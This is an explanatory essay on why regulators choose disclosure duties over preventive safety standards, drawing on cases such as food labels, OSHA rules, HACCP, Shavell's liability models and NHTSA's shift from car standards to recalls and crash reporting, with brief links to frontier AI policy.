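# Why Regulators Turn to Disclosure Duties Instead of Preventive Safety Standards

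## Two kinds of rule, duties to disclose and duties to prevent

Governments use two broad kinds of legal rule to reduce the harm that products and business activities cause. A preventive standard sets requirements that a product or activity must meet to prevent harm. A disclosure duty is a duty to give information to the public, affected people or a regulator, and it does not require any change to the product or activity. Nutrition labels, company accounts and accident reports are examples of disclosure. Disclosure duties have multiplied since the 1980s, above all in the United States, and legislators are now applying them to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models. Several early AI laws impose transparency requirements, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) judged it too early to assess their effect.

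Restaurants in Los Angeles County are subject to both kinds of rule. The county has a hygiene code, and public health inspectors check that restaurants comply. Diners benefit from the code even if they have never heard of it. Since 1998 the county has also required managers to post in the window a letter grade, from A to C, that reflects the latest inspection. This duty gives people the inspector's findings when they are deciding where to eat, but adds no hygiene requirement. *Full Disclosure* (Fung, Graham and Weil, 2007), a study of eighteen disclosure policies, reports that early research found higher revenue at restaurants with good grades, lower revenue at those with a C, cleaner kitchens and fewer hospital admissions for food-related illness. Because inspectors enforced the code throughout and the grades depend on their inspections, the research measures the effect of adding posting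 to a preventive standard, not the effect of posting alone.

Workplace safety rules also built up in layers. Massachusetts passed a factory law in 1886, and the early state laws set standards such as shields on machinery and limits on dust. From 1902, states added compensation insurance, which charged employers with worse injury records higher premiums. The federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) did not require employers to inform workers about hazardous chemicals until 1983, and it kept its existing standards alongside the new requirement.

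### Who receives the information

A disclosure duty reduces harm only if somebody acts on the information. Fung and colleagues describe a cycle in which an organisation publishes information, readers understand it and care about it, they change what they do, and the organisation notices and changes in response. Readers can respond without reducing the harm, as when shoppers read a label and switch to cookies with less sugar but more saturated fat, which does not lower their risk of heart disease. The effect of a disclosure duty depends largely on who the readers are and what they are able to do.

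Disclosure duties owed to consumers work by changing what people buy. Congress required nutrition labels on packaged food in 1990 in the hope that shoppers would choose healthier products and companies would make more of them. Dalley (2007), in *The Use and Misuse of Disclosure as a Regulatory System*, lists the conditions for this to happen. Buyers must care enough about the information to change their decision. They must have a choice, which patients often lack when an insurer or a doctor picks the hospital. The producer must be able to alter the product, and everyone involved must behave at least somewhat rationally. If any of these conditions fails, an accurate label that complies with the law can still have no effect.

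Investors use disclosures to judge what a security is worth. Few have the time or skill to study company filings, but professional traders and analysts do, and their trading moves the price. An investor who has read nothing still gets some protection by trading at that price. Dalley stresses that this setting is unusual. An organised market condenses many documents into one price, and a shopper choosing a salad dressing has no equivalent.

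Other disclosure duties serve people who bear a risk without having bought anything. OSHA's 1983 rule is based on the assumption that workers who understand a chemical hazard will avoid it or demand higher pay, which gives the employer a reason to reduce exposure. The assumption is weak where workers have few other jobs to choose from. Neighbours of a factory cannot respond by refusing to buy something, so their influence is mostly political. After a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed more than 2,000 people in 1984, Congress required American manufacturers to publish their toxic releases every year, factory by factory and chemical by chemical. Graham (2001), in *Information as Risk Regulation*, recounts that the day before manufacturers sent in their first figures, the chief executive of the chemical company Monsanto promised to eliminate 90 percent of its toxic air pollution.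 Reported releases fell by nearly half within a decade, but Fung and colleagues found no systematic audit of the data and note that changes in estimating methods sometimes produced sudden drops in the reported figures.

Reports to regulators can work without a public audience. The US Clean Air Act, for example, requires businesses to sample their emissions and certify compliance to the government. Incident reporting is a duty of the same type, triggered by a harmful or dangerous event. Graham distinguishes such reporting from disclosure as a regulatory tool in its own right, because the reports are meant to help officials write and enforce standards. An agency can compare reports from many firms and find patterns that no single firm could see. It can also send inspectors, order repairs, or begin rulemaking, the procedure by which an agency uses its statutory powers to make binding rules.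 A confidential report to an agency with such powers can therefore prevent harm, whereas a label has little effect unless people read it.

The report's usefulness also depends on the agency that receives it. Louis Brandeis, the lawyer whose 1913 articles inspired American securities disclosure, argued that filing a statement with the government was not enough and that investors needed the facts in large type in every circular and advertisement. *The Power of Publicity* (2002), the opening chapter of Mary Graham's book on disclosure, presents this as a founding principle of modern disclosure systems. The objection is sound when the agency cannot or will not act on what is filed, but much weaker when it can.

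Some schemes combine public and confidential reporting. In 1999 the US Institute of Medicine estimated that medical errors killed between 44,000 and 98,000 Americans a year, and it proposed two tiers of reporting. Hospitals would have to disclose publicly each error that caused death or serious injury. Staff would voluntarily report less serious errors and near misses (events that could have caused harm but did not) in confidence. The institute wanted the public reports to put pressure on hospitals and the confidential ones to give managers the knowledge to improve safety.

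### What a preventive standard can require

Preventive standards differ in how much choice they leave the firm. A design standard prescribes the means, such as a guard on a machine or the scrubbers that American law in the 1970s required manufacturers and utilities to fit to their smokestacks. An inspector can check compliance at a glance, but a firm gets no credit for finding a better method. A performance standard sets the result, such as a maximum level of emissions, and lets the firm choose how to reach it, so it works only where someone can measure the result.

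A management rule requires a firm to identify its own hazards, plan how to control them and follow the plan. This suits regulators who know less about the hazards than the firm does. Massachusetts combines a planning duty with a disclosure duty by requiring manufacturers and users of listed chemicals to inform the public each year about their current use and to submit plans for reducing it.

Approval before sale goes further than the other forms because nobody may sell the product until a regulator has judged the evidence on it, as with prescription drugs. Design and performance standards usually let a doubtful product reach buyers before an inspector sees it, whereas approval before sale keeps it off the market and the firm must resolve the doubt. An outright ban is stricter still, and *The Power of Publicity* concedes that a ban may suit immediate and serious risks better than disclosure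 does.

The deeper difference between the two kinds of rule is who decides how much risk is acceptable. Under a preventive standard, legislators or officials decide, and a manager can find out whether the firm complies. Under a duty to disclose to the public, the level of risk results from the separate choices of shoppers, workers, investors and neighbours. Fung and colleagues point out that the firm gets an ambiguous signal from these choices, and that both the firm and its audience are free to do nothing.

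Disclosure duties can also cover what safety standards allow. In 1996 Congress required some 55,000 American public water systems to send customers annual reports on all detectable contaminants, including those present in legal amounts. Supporters think this pushes the systems to be more vigilant than the law requires. Dalley cites the reports as a scheme with no obvious goal, because it is unclear how readers would use the information.

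### The growth of disclosure

The earliest duty to disclose that Dalley knows of dates from 1360, when an English rule against selling fish in secret replaced a rule that fixed the price. In the United States, Congress required accurate food labels in 1906 and company disclosures to investors in 1933 and 1934. But for most of the twentieth century, American legislators addressed health and safety mainly with rules and penalties.

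*The Power of Publicity* describes disclosure as a "third wave" of modern risk regulation. Regulators in the 1960s and 1970s relied on rules and penalties, and those of the 1980s turned to taxes, subsidies and tradable permits. From the mid-1980s, Congress and the state legislatures passed scores of laws requiring organisations to publish the risks they create. Dalley also dates the surge to the 1980s, links it to the Reagan administration's preference for informing over regulating, and estimates that dozens, possibly hundreds, of American schemes rely on disclosure.

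These accounts give different reasons for the increase. Fung and colleagues emphasise that some modern risks vary with the person and the place, so a uniform rule handles them badly. Outlawing saturated fat, they observe, was neither feasible nor desirable. They also credit the Internet, public scepticism about government, and economic research on markets in which sellers know more than buyers. Dalley raises the possibility that the increase reflects regulated firms' growing skill at using the legislative process to avoid direct regulation. If Dalley's explanation holds, some disclosure duties took the place of preventive standards, whereas if the risks were unsuited to uniform rules, many did not, because no preventive standard was ever practical.

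### Three meanings of drift

In this history, a "drift from prevention to disclosure" can describe three different events, each of which leaves different evidence.

A legislature may choose disclosure from the start and never set a preventive standard. Congress did this with vehicle rollovers in 2000, after a run of deaths in sport utility vehicles. Legislators could not quickly agree on a minimum stability standard, so they required rollover ratings for new models instead. To show that anything was lost through such a choice, a historian has to find a preventive proposal that was workable and had support.

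An agency may have the power to set standards but stop using it and rely on disclosure instead. This shift is easy to miss because the statute stays the same. Dalley argues that the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, turns to disclosure where it lacks the authority or political will to regulate directly. In 2003 the commission proposed letting shareholders nominate company directors in certain circumstances. It shelved the proposal under heavy criticism and instead required companies to disclose how their boards handle nominations. A single abandoned proposal is weak evidence of a habit, though, and a long run of years in which an agency wrote only disclosure rules would be stronger evidence.

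Finally, a government may repeal a preventive standard but keep the disclosure duty. The medieval fish rule comes close to this. So does the proposal of some American legislators, under the slogan "deregulate and disclose", to replace limits on campaign money with public disclosure of it. Repeals are the easiest form of drift to document because each has a date and a text.

### What evidence would show a real drift

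A long list of disclosure laws cannot show any of this. Fung and colleagues searched American federal regulations from 1996 to 2005 and found 133 final rules that used disclosure, but they acknowledged that the number of other rules was hard to estimate. Without that number, we can't tell whether disclosure's share of rules rose, fell or held steady. Many of the 133 rules, such as a 1997 amendment to the serving sizes on food labels, refined older disclosure laws. Fung and colleagues also note that ten of their fifteen American cases date from 1986 or later, but they selected the cases, so the proportion is weak evidence about legislation as a whole.

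A proper test counts both kinds of rule in the same field, over the same period, with the same method. Holzinger, Knill and Schäfer (2006), in *Rhetoric or Reality?*, did something close to this for European Union environmental law. They classified 261 legal measures from 1967 to 2000 by their central instrument. "Interventionist" measures, which include emission limits, technical specifications, bans and other obligations, made up the entire total until 1976 and again from 1982 to 1986. Their share then fell to 82.4 percent in 1987–1992 and 78.6 percent in 1993–2000. The law changed far less than the language of European officials, who had spent those years calling for a new style of governance.

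Even these figures do not directly show whether regulation has shifted toward disclosure. Rights to information made up only 0.8 percent of the measures, and the share that interventionist rules lost went largely to financial aid, voluntary agreements and other soft instruments. Duties to supply information made up 20.7 percent, but Holzinger and colleagues counted them as interventionist. A test for a shift to disclosure would have to take them out of that category and track their share over time. The figures also weight every measure equally, so a major emission limit counts the same as a minor reporting form. Results differ between fields as well. *Choosing environmental policy instruments*, a comparison covering four decades, found that the EU still relied heavily on traditional regulation for air pollution but often used softer instruments for the environmental side of energy policy.

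A falling share of preventive standards would not show what caused the decline. A government hostile to regulation might repeal standards in the same decade that disclosure duties multiply, with neither trend affecting the other. Displacement, in which a disclosure duty makes a preventive standard less likely or weaker, and escalation, in which the duty makes a standard more likely or better designed, are both causal claims. To establish displacement, a researcher needs cases in which officials had a workable standard in front of them and gave it up because a disclosure duty was available or already in force. The places to look are legislative records and the reasons agencies publish when they withdraw a proposal.

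## Regulators often lack the knowledge to set a standard

An agency that rejects a workable standard usually has to give a reason, and the most respectable one is that it does not know enough to write a good rule. This lack of knowledge is also the strongest general argument for disclosure duties. A plant's managers know things that an inspector who visits once a year does not, such as which valve sticks and how often. Officials who write a standard without this knowledge may require an expensive precaution that does little, or miss the one that matters. A reporting duty costs them far less and may give them the knowledge they need.

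Differences between firms make it harder for regulators to know what to require. Coglianese and Lazer (2003) recount in *Management-Based Regulation* that when the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wrote safety rules for fruit juice, a narrow industry, it observed that no two processors had the same combination of materials, technique and premises. Technology also changes, so a rule that fits this year's equipment may not fit the next generation. Coglianese and Crum (2025) argue in *Leashes, not guardrails* that AI combines both difficulties to an unusual degree. A ban on racial variables, for example, would not stop a model from discriminating through zip codes that correlate with race. But they accept that an AI-assisted car brake could face the same test as any other brake. Regulators know more about some uses of a technology than others, and lack of knowledge is a weak reason not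 to set a standard where a good test already exists.

### Controlling risk before or after harm

*Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983; published in the *Journal of Legal Studies* in 1984) compares two ways of controlling accidents and works out when regulators' lack of knowledge should determine the choice between them. Safety regulation restricts what a firm does before anyone is harmed, while liability lets the firm act and makes it pay for any harm afterwards. Which works better depends on who knows more about the risk, whether the firm could pay for all the harm it might do, whether it would face a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

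Shavell's companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), puts most of the argument in mathematical form. Let x be a firm's spending on care, p(x) the probability of an accident, which falls as spending rises, and h the harm an accident would do. The best level of care for society minimises x + p(x)h. Each firm knows its own h, but the regulator knows only how h varies across the industry and must set one standard for everyone. The best uniform standard is the level of care that suits a firm with average h. Firms with below-average h then spend too much on care, and those with above-average h spend too little. The resulting loss to society grows as firms differ more.

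Liability avoids the error because each firm acts on what it knows, but a firm may not expect to pay for all the harm it causes. A firm with assets y and a probability q of being sued minimises x + p(x) × q × min(h, y), since it cannot lose more than it owns. Suppose a firm could cause $1 billion of harm, owns $200 million and has an even chance of escaping suit. It will treat the harm as a cost of $100 million, a tenth of the true figure, and spend too little on safety even if it fully understands the danger. Shavell points out that even large firms can cause more harm than their assets would cover, and that victims of pollution or illness often cannot trace the source.

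Reporting duties improve some of these conditions, mainly the regulator's knowledge, and leave others unchanged. If the regulator can learn from reports how dangerous each firm is, it no longer has to treat all firms alike. Shavell also extends the model to a case in which the regulator alone knows some part of the danger common to all firms, and firms that underestimate it take too little care. Pooled reports from a whole industry could plausibly give the regulator this knowledge.

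Public reports may also help victims identify who harmed them, which raises the chance of a lawsuit. But this gives firms a reason not to look for hazards, and they cannot report hazards they haven't studied. Ramakrishnan, writing in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, warns that the prospect of liability can discourage frontier AI developers from investigating and disclosing poorly understood risks, although society relies heavily on them to find those risks.

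Incident reports resemble liability in their running costs. Shavell's later dictionary entry, *liability for accidents* (2008), explains that liability incurs administrative costs only when harm occurs, whereas regulation usually incurs them more often. Incident reports are also filed only when something goes wrong, although the agency still has to pay people who can interpret them.

However, reporting incidents does not give a firm more assets to pay for the harm it causes. Economists call a firm that could not pay for that harm "judgment-proof", and an article in Lawfare, a publication on law and security, lists this problem among the reasons frontier AI firms underinvest in safety. A judgment-proof firm can report every incident promptly and still have the same weak incentive to prevent the next one.

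Shavell concluded that regulation and liability often work best together. Under this combination, the standard should be somewhat lower than it would be under regulation alone, because liability pushes the more dangerous firms to do more than the standard requires. But when firms' assets or the chance of a lawsuit are low enough, liability adds nothing, and the regulator should set the standard at the full level that regulation alone would call for. The economists Schwartzstein and Shleifer later argued that society can benefit from gathering information in advance about how risky firms are and basing safety standards on it.

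LawAI, a research institute on law and AI, sees a reason to prefer liability in expert disagreement as well as in missing facts. Officials who approve products must be able to tell acceptable from unacceptable risks, which is hard while experts dispute the underlying assessments. Courts can assign responsibility afterwards without prior agreement. This is an advantage for moderate harms, but it shrinks as the possible harm outgrows the assets of the firm that would have to pay.

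### Management rules

Officials who don't know the right safeguard can still use a management rule, which requires the firm to find one. Coglianese and Lazer argue that design standards suit industries with similar firms and stable technology, while performance standards suit harms that officials can measure cheaply. They find the case for management rules strongest where neither condition holds.

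American meat inspectors used to examine carcasses by sight and smell, which does not detect bacteria. Laboratory tests do, but processors sometimes have to ship perishable meat before the results arrive. In 1996 the US Department of Agriculture therefore required meat and poultry firms to adopt a system called Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points (HACCP). Each firm lists the hazards at every stage of production, finds the points where it can control them and sets its own limit for each point. It then monitors those points, keeps records and corrects any breach. Inspectors may review the firm's plan and records and take their own samples.

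Disclosure and planning duties overlap. Coglianese and Lazer call a disclosure duty meant to make managers more aware of the harm they cause an "elementary" management rule, because gathering information is the first step in any plan. A full management rule also requires the firm to draw up procedures based on what it finds, and often to follow them. Under the Massachusetts planning duty for toxic chemicals, a state-authorised planner must certify the firm's plan, but the firm need not carry it out. In one survey, about 80 percent of facilities said they had carried out at least some of the projects they identified, which suggests that many firms had never looked for worthwhile savings.

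When a firm's interests differ from the public's, requiring it to follow its plan can discourage honest planning. In an example from Coglianese and Lazer, a firm sees a 10 percent chance that planning will uncover a change worth $1 million to it, and a 10 percent chance that planning will uncover a $2 million change that helps only the public but that the regulator will require. The firm expects to lose $100,000, before the cost of planning, so it would rather not plan. If it must plan, it does better to leave out the hazard that is expensive to fix. A regulator that relies on the firm's knowledge is therefore most vulnerable to concealment of the hazards that outsiders are least likely to spot.

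Much therefore depends on how officials check the plans. They can approve each plan before the firm uses it, keep submitted plans on file, or review them during later inspections or after an accident. Canada required prior approval of fish processors' plans. The FDA, which had fewer resources, did not require prior approval and inspected each processor about once a year. In about half of those inspections, the product line the inspectors had chosen was not running, so they could only read the paperwork. Three years into the programme, most fish processors still had plans that broke the rule.

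The Department of Agriculture had inspectors in every meat plant, but when it reviewed 47 plants in depth in 2000–01, it found significant violations in 44. Nearly all of those 44 had an incomplete hazard analysis. Inspectors could check whether a plant followed its safety plan but often lacked the expertise to judge whether the plan was adequate. Officials in the two largest inspection offices estimated that reviewing every plan could take them up to five more years.

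*Salmonella* contamination still fell by between about 10 and 60 percent after the rule, depending on the type of meat. These before-and-after comparisons do not control for other causes, so they do not show how much of the fall was due to HACCP. The department also set limits on *Salmonella* and *E. coli* alongside the planning rule, which makes the effect of the plans harder to isolate. In Massachusetts, toxic emissions dropped by 87 percent between 1990 and 1999, but many other New England states also beat the national average without a comparable planning law. Coglianese and Nash (2005), in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, judged the results too modest and unreliable for such strategies to be the mainstay of environmental protection.

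Management rules reduce what the regulator must know but still require expertise. Carrigan, Febrizio and Shapiro (2020), in *Regulating Agencies*, note that officials struggle to recognise a plan made in good faith when firms are dissimilar, the same condition that makes planning rules attractive. They also explain that plain disclosure is appealing because it requires few resources from the regulator, since firms collect the information and outsiders do much of the monitoring. But its influence on firms appears to fade over time.

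### What information is worth

A regulator that can obtain better information still has to decide whether to wait for it. Suppose an accident at a firm would cost $1 billion. A safeguard costs the firm $5 million a year and reduces the annual probability of the accident by either 0.1 or 1 percentage point, which the regulator considers equally likely.

If the true figure is 0.1 points, the safeguard prevents $1 million of expected harm a year, for a net loss of $4 million. If it is 1 point, the safeguard prevents $10 million, for a net gain of $5 million. The two figures are equally likely, so a mandate today has an expected value of $0.5 million a year. If the regulator learns the true figure first, it will impose the safeguard only if the figure is 1 point, which raises the expected value to $2.5 million a year. Learning the figure first is therefore worth $2 million a year, and reports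 that supply it for less are worth their cost.

If the accident instead cost $10 billion, the safeguard would yield a net benefit of $5 million a year in the worse case and $95 million in the better one. The regulator would impose it either way, so the true figure wouldn't affect the decision.

| Net value per year, in millions of dollars | Accident costs $1 billion | Accident costs $10 billion |
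|---|---|---|
| Safeguard cuts the probability by 0.1 points | −4 | 5 |
| Safeguard cuts the probability by 1 point | 5 | 95 |
| Expected value of a mandate now | 0.5 | 50 |
| Expected value once the true figure is known | 2.5 | 50 |
| Value of knowing the true figure | 2 | 0 |

In the second case, each year of waiting costs an expected $50 million. Reports are useful for this decision only if they could change it, which with these odds means the accident would have to cost between $500 million and $5 billion. Below that range the safeguard is never worth its cost, and above it the safeguard always is. The need for more data is therefore a good reason to wait only if officials can say which finding would lead them to a different rule. This reason is weakest for the largest harms, so the trade-off that writers on AI policy call the "evidence dilemma" is less symmetrical than it sounds.

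Reports may still be useful for other purposes, such as improving the safeguard or deciding where to send inspectors. Even in the $1 billion case, the value of information does not by itself justify delay, because a regulator could mandate the safeguard now, collect reports while it is in force and lift the mandate if it does little. This earns the expected $0.5 million in the first year as well as the $2.5 million a year afterwards. Waiting is better only if the safeguard is expensive to install and remove, or if officials would find it hard to withdraw the rule. Waiting may also teach officials less, because nobody can measure what a safeguard does until some firms use it.

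### Rare disasters and near misses

The calculation above depends on reports revealing the true figure, but for rare events they may reveal almost nothing for years. If ten firms each have an independent 2 percent chance of disaster a year, the probability that all ten get through a year safely is 0.98^10, or about 82 percent. The probability of three years in a row without a disaster is about 55 percent, even though the industry suffers one disaster every five years on average. A regulator should therefore expect to receive no disaster reports in most years, whether or not the industry is acceptably safe.

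Years without a disaster are just as poor a guide to whether a safeguard works. If all ten firms install the safeguard from the example, each firm's annual risk falls from 2 percent to either 1.9 or 1 percent. The chance of a year without a disaster is about 83 percent in the first case and 90 percent in the second. After one such year, a regulator who began with even odds should put the chance that the safeguard is the more effective kind at 52 percent. Reaching 90 percent would take about 24 such years in a row.

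Near misses can supply evidence much sooner than accidents because there are more of them. On 29 January 2025, a US Army helicopter and an American Airlines jet collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people aboard. National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigators then examined records from October 2021 to December 2024 and found that helicopters and commercial planes had come close to each other 15,214 times in 944,179 commercial operations at the airport (Michigan Public, 2025). In 85 cases they were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet apart vertically, an average of more than two such encounters a month. Collisions alone would have given the regulator no warning, but these encounters were frequent enough that a change in the route or procedures could have shown its effect within a year or so.

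The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates the airspace, did not use the figures in time. Jennifer Homendy, who chairs the NTSB, told reporters that they came from a voluntary reporting system that the "FAA could have used any time", according to FlightGlobal. The NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) adds that the agency also failed to act on warnings from local air traffic controllers. The board cited as probable cause the placement of a helicopter route close to a runway approach and the agency's failure to review routes and data regularly. The FAA had the reports and the power to move the route, but it had no one whose job was to analyse the data and decide what to do.

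Near misses can make people feel safer. Homendy's (2026) testimony to Congress, *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, described how controllers routinely let helicopter pilots take responsibility for keeping clear of planes they could see. Because this had worked so many times, controllers came to expect it to work, and deviations became harder to notice. The same record can support the conclusion that the system copes well or that it depends on luck.

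A rise in voluntary near-miss reports may mean more danger or only more willingness to report. Near-miss counts are informative about disasters only if the two have similar causes. Aircraft passing too close meet this condition, because a collision is the same event with less distance between the aircraft. For a new technology, nobody may yet know which small failures lead to large ones, and a long list of minor incidents could direct attention to the wrong hazard.

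### Irreversible harm

Each year the regulator waits for evidence, there is an 18 percent chance that at least one of the ten firms in the example will cause a disaster. If the damage is repairable, the regulator can add the expected loss to the cost of waiting and compare it with the value of the information, as above. This comparison does not work when the damage is irreparable. A regulator can use what it learns from a disaster only if there is still something to protect, and compensation cannot bring back the dead or restore a destroyed ecosystem. Liability does not solve the problem either, because no firm has the assets to pay for a harm of that size.

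Standards have lasting drawbacks too. Coglianese and Crum fear that rigid rules for AI would deprive society of the benefits of innovation. But officials can amend or repeal a bad standard. If they do so late, society may lose some years of progress, but most of the later benefits remain available. Because a bad standard can be reversed, regulators have a reason to accept more risk of an unnecessary rule, and to ask for less evidence before acting, when the harm they want to prevent is irreversible.

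A regulator who poorly understands a danger may not know which rule to write, and a mandate may force firms to buy a safeguard that doesn't prevent the harm. Management rules are useful here because officials can require firms to analyse their hazards before anyone has identified the best safeguard. Inspectors who read a fish processor's plan only after a contamination accident can still protect its later customers, but when a harm is irreversible, they must judge the plan before the activity begins.

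## Safety standards are slow to make and easy to challenge in court

An agency may know enough to write a safety standard, but adopting it can take years and end in a lawsuit. In the United States, recalls and reporting duties avoid some of the hardest steps, so officials have a reason to prefer them even where a standard would protect people better.

### The steps of a US safety rule

An agency must first gather evidence, and its statute determines what it must prove. OSHA's *Chemical Management and Permissible Exposure Limits (PELs)* (2014) sets out the tests for a limit on a workplace chemical. OSHA must show that current exposure poses a significant risk of material harm and that the limit would substantially reduce it. It must also show that industry has or can develop the technology to comply, and that the cost would not threaten the industry's existence or competitive structure.

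The significant-risk requirement comes from a 1980 Supreme Court case on benzene, which causes leukaemia. OSHA had cut the limit from 10 parts per million to 1 because the evidence did not show any safe level. The Court rejected the new limit because OSHA had not first shown that the old one left workers at significant risk. It gave a one-in-a-thousand chance of death as an example of a significant risk. OSHA has relied on that figure since, usually by estimating how many of 1,000 workers would die or fall seriously ill after 45 years of exposure.

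Safety standards from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates cars, must be practicable, use objective terms and meet the need for safety. A recall requires much less evidence than a standard. *From Command and Control to Collaboration and Deference*, Mashaw and Harfst's 2017 history of the agency, explains that courts in the 1970s let NHTSA establish a defect by showing more than a trivial number of failures in a safety-related part, even if it could not explain the cause or point to a single accident. To impose a reporting duty, an agency mainly has to justify its need for the information.

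Next, the agency estimates costs and benefits, and the White House reviews the most important rules. The Cato Institute's *What Regulatory Ossification* mentions a worker safety rule that spent three years in this review. The estimates can also count against a rule. After Congress ordered NHTSA to improve drivers' rear view, the agency calculated that cameras would save 13 to 15 lives a year at $15.9 million to $26.3 million each, well above the $6.1 million at which it valued a life at the time. NHTSA issued the rule in 2014 because Congress had demanded it, and Mashaw and Harfst doubt that White House reviewers would otherwise have accepted it.

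Recalls do not go through this review. Mashaw and Harfst estimate that recalls cost roughly $4 billion a year if owners return every vehicle, compared with about $5.5 billion for all of NHTSA's major safety rules between 2002 and 2012. Nobody has shown that recalls produce benefits on that scale. The White House budget office does review reporting duties, under a law meant to limit paperwork, but it asks narrower questions. In a 2026 notice on crash reports, for example, NHTSA has to describe the purpose of the reports, who receives them and any change in the burden on companies.

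The agency also publishes its proposal, invites comments from anyone and responds to the important ones in the final rule. The Eno Center for Transportation's *Negotiated Rulemaking* found that NHTSA took just over three years, from May 2012 to June 2015, to turn its proposal on stability control for heavy vehicles into a final rule. The agency's head told a Senate hearing in 2016 that some other rules had taken six, eight and ten years. By contrast, NHTSA negotiates most recalls with the manufacturer and seldom needs a formal order.

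Companies can then challenge the finished rule in court before they have to comply with it. This is a particular problem for standards meant to force the development of new technology. Judges may ask for real-world evidence that the technology works, and little exists because few cars have it. An agency that never starts a rule runs almost no legal risk, since courts rarely review inaction.

### From car standards to recalls

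Congress created the federal car safety programme in 1966 to make manufacturers develop protection they would not have offered on their own. It expected the programme to rely mainly on general standards, and added the power to recall defective cars almost as an afterthought. By the mid-1980s the agency running the programme relied mainly on recalls. Mashaw and Harfst attribute this change to a legal and political system that made rules hard to issue and recalls easy.

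Between 1968 and 1978, courts decided ten lawsuits over NHTSA's rules, and the agency lost six. The most damaging loss, in 1972, concerned airbags and other "passive restraints", which protect occupants who take no action themselves. The court accepted much of the standard but sent it back because NHTSA had not specified the crash-test dummies precisely enough. In 1978 another court struck down a truck braking standard that would have pushed manufacturers towards antilock brakes. During roughly the same period, NHTSA won several cases on recalls.

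Congress and the public also resisted preventive standards. The 1972 ruling still let manufacturers use a device that prevented a car from starting until its occupants had buckled up. Drivers hated it, and in 1974 Congress banned it, although supporters estimated that it might save 10,000 lives a year. The same law required manufacturers to repair recalled cars for free, doubled the fines and gave NHTSA power to demand documents and inspect plants.

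According to NHTSA, no major new standard took effect between 1974 and 1986. Meanwhile, recalls grew from about 15 million vehicles in 1966–1970 to over 39 million in 1976–1980. In the three decades to 2015, manufacturers recalled about 641 million vehicles and pieces of equipment for defects, nearly four times the total for the previous two decades.

Mashaw and Harfst classify recalls as a form of information disclosure. The manufacturer must announce the defect, but the owner decides whether to bring the car in, and about a quarter of recalled vehicles go unrepaired. Because the manufacturer must also offer a repair, a recall falls between a disclosure duty and a preventive safety standard.

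Recalls are a poor substitute for standards because defects cause few crashes. In a large federal survey published in 2008, the condition of the vehicle accounted for 2.4 percent of accidents, and driver error or road conditions for about 95 percent. Repairing a defective part does not protect people when a driver makes a mistake, but a standard can. In 1988 a court also refused to order a recall of General Motors cars whose rear wheels allegedly locked too early under braking. The cars were no worse than comparable models, and the court said NHTSA would have to write a rule to fix a weakness common to the industry.

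Rulemaking revived after 2002, mostly because Congress ordered it. NHTSA issued eight major safety rules over the next decade, and all of them required technology that manufacturers were already installing, had promised to install or could easily adopt. The agency expected 73 percent of new vehicles to have rear cameras by 2018 even without its rule. It also proposed requiring automatic reversal on one-touch power windows, although every such window it found already had the feature. It estimated both the costs and the benefits of that rule at zero, and withdrew the proposal in 2011.

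These rules attracted few lawsuits, but they probably changed little. The early airbag campaign shows what a more demanding approach might have achieved. Mashaw and Harfst argue that the prospect of a mandate drove the development of airbags, which were ready for mass use many years before regulation put them in large numbers of cars. They believe thousands of people who died in the meantime might have lived.

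NHTSA also increasingly used safety ratings and voluntary agreements. In 2015 ten carmakers promised to make automatic emergency braking standard equipment, under an agreement that NHTSA could not enforce. The agency adopted a binding standard in 2024 but has since proposed giving manufacturers more time to comply, as announced in NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*.

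### Reports on defects and on automated driving

A scandal over Firestone tyres, whose treads could separate at speed, led Congress to pass a reporting law in 2000. The law requires manufacturers to send NHTSA quarterly "early warning" reports on deaths and injuries, property damage claims, consumer complaints, warranty claims and their own field investigations. It also raised the maximum civil penalty to $15 million and introduced prison terms of up to 15 years for concealing information about suspected defects.

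The same law also ordered NHTSA to act on tyre strength, tyre labels, pressure warnings, rollover tests and child seats. These mandates were modest. The existing passenger tyre standard was more than thirty years old and so outdated that NHTSA had stopped enforcing it, and manufacturers supported an upgrade. Only the pressure warning required something fairly new from the industry. The scandal produced a strong reporting duty and mostly weak standards, but there is no sign that Congress dropped a stronger set of standards in exchange for the reports.

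The reports also did less than Congress hoped. General Motors recalled millions of cars with faulty ignition switches in 2014, years after the first signs of trouble. The Transportation Department's inspector general then concluded that inadequate data and analysis were undermining NHTSA's search for defects. The agency had more information than it could use, as happened with the helicopter route near Reagan National Airport. It was receiving over 45,000 consumer complaints a year on top of the manufacturers' reports.

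In June 2021 NHTSA again turned to reporting, ordering manufacturers and operators to report crashes involving automated driving systems, which do all the driving under certain conditions, and the more advanced driver-assistance systems, which a human must supervise. Because it relied on its power to demand information about possible defects, it could issue the order without first proposing a rule and taking comments. A safety standard would have required a test of safe driving, and nobody had yet agreed on one.

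The reports are hard to interpret. NHTSA warns that several companies may report the same crash and give different details. The data also do not include the number of miles each fleet drives, so readers cannot tell whether one company's vehicles crash more often than another's.

In April 2025 NHTSA amended the order for the third time, effective 16 June. Companies now have five days to report a serious crash, up from one, and no longer have to report driver-assistance crashes whose only notable consequence was that a vehicle needed towing. The agency's chief counsel, quoted in FleetOwner's *NHTSA loosens autonomous vehicle regulations* (2025), said the changes would let manufacturers "spend less time on unnecessary process". According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), NHTSA also opened its programme of exemptions for automated vehicles to those built in the United States. The federal government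 was thus loosening its reporting duty and its existing standards at the same time.

No federal standard for how an automated vehicle must drive was in force by late 2026. One proposal would drop the brake pedal requirement, which makes no sense for a car without a human driver (Popa, 2026, *Trump DOT proposes dropping brake pedal requirement for autonomous vehicles*). The administration was also working on new requirements for how automated vehicles behave on the road (Claims Journal, 2026, *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push*). NHTSA planned to begin by asking the public how to assess the vehicles' safety, and said the eventual tests should be objective, practicable and repeatable. The words "objective" and "practicable" come from the 1966 statute, and industry used them against the agency in the 1970s.

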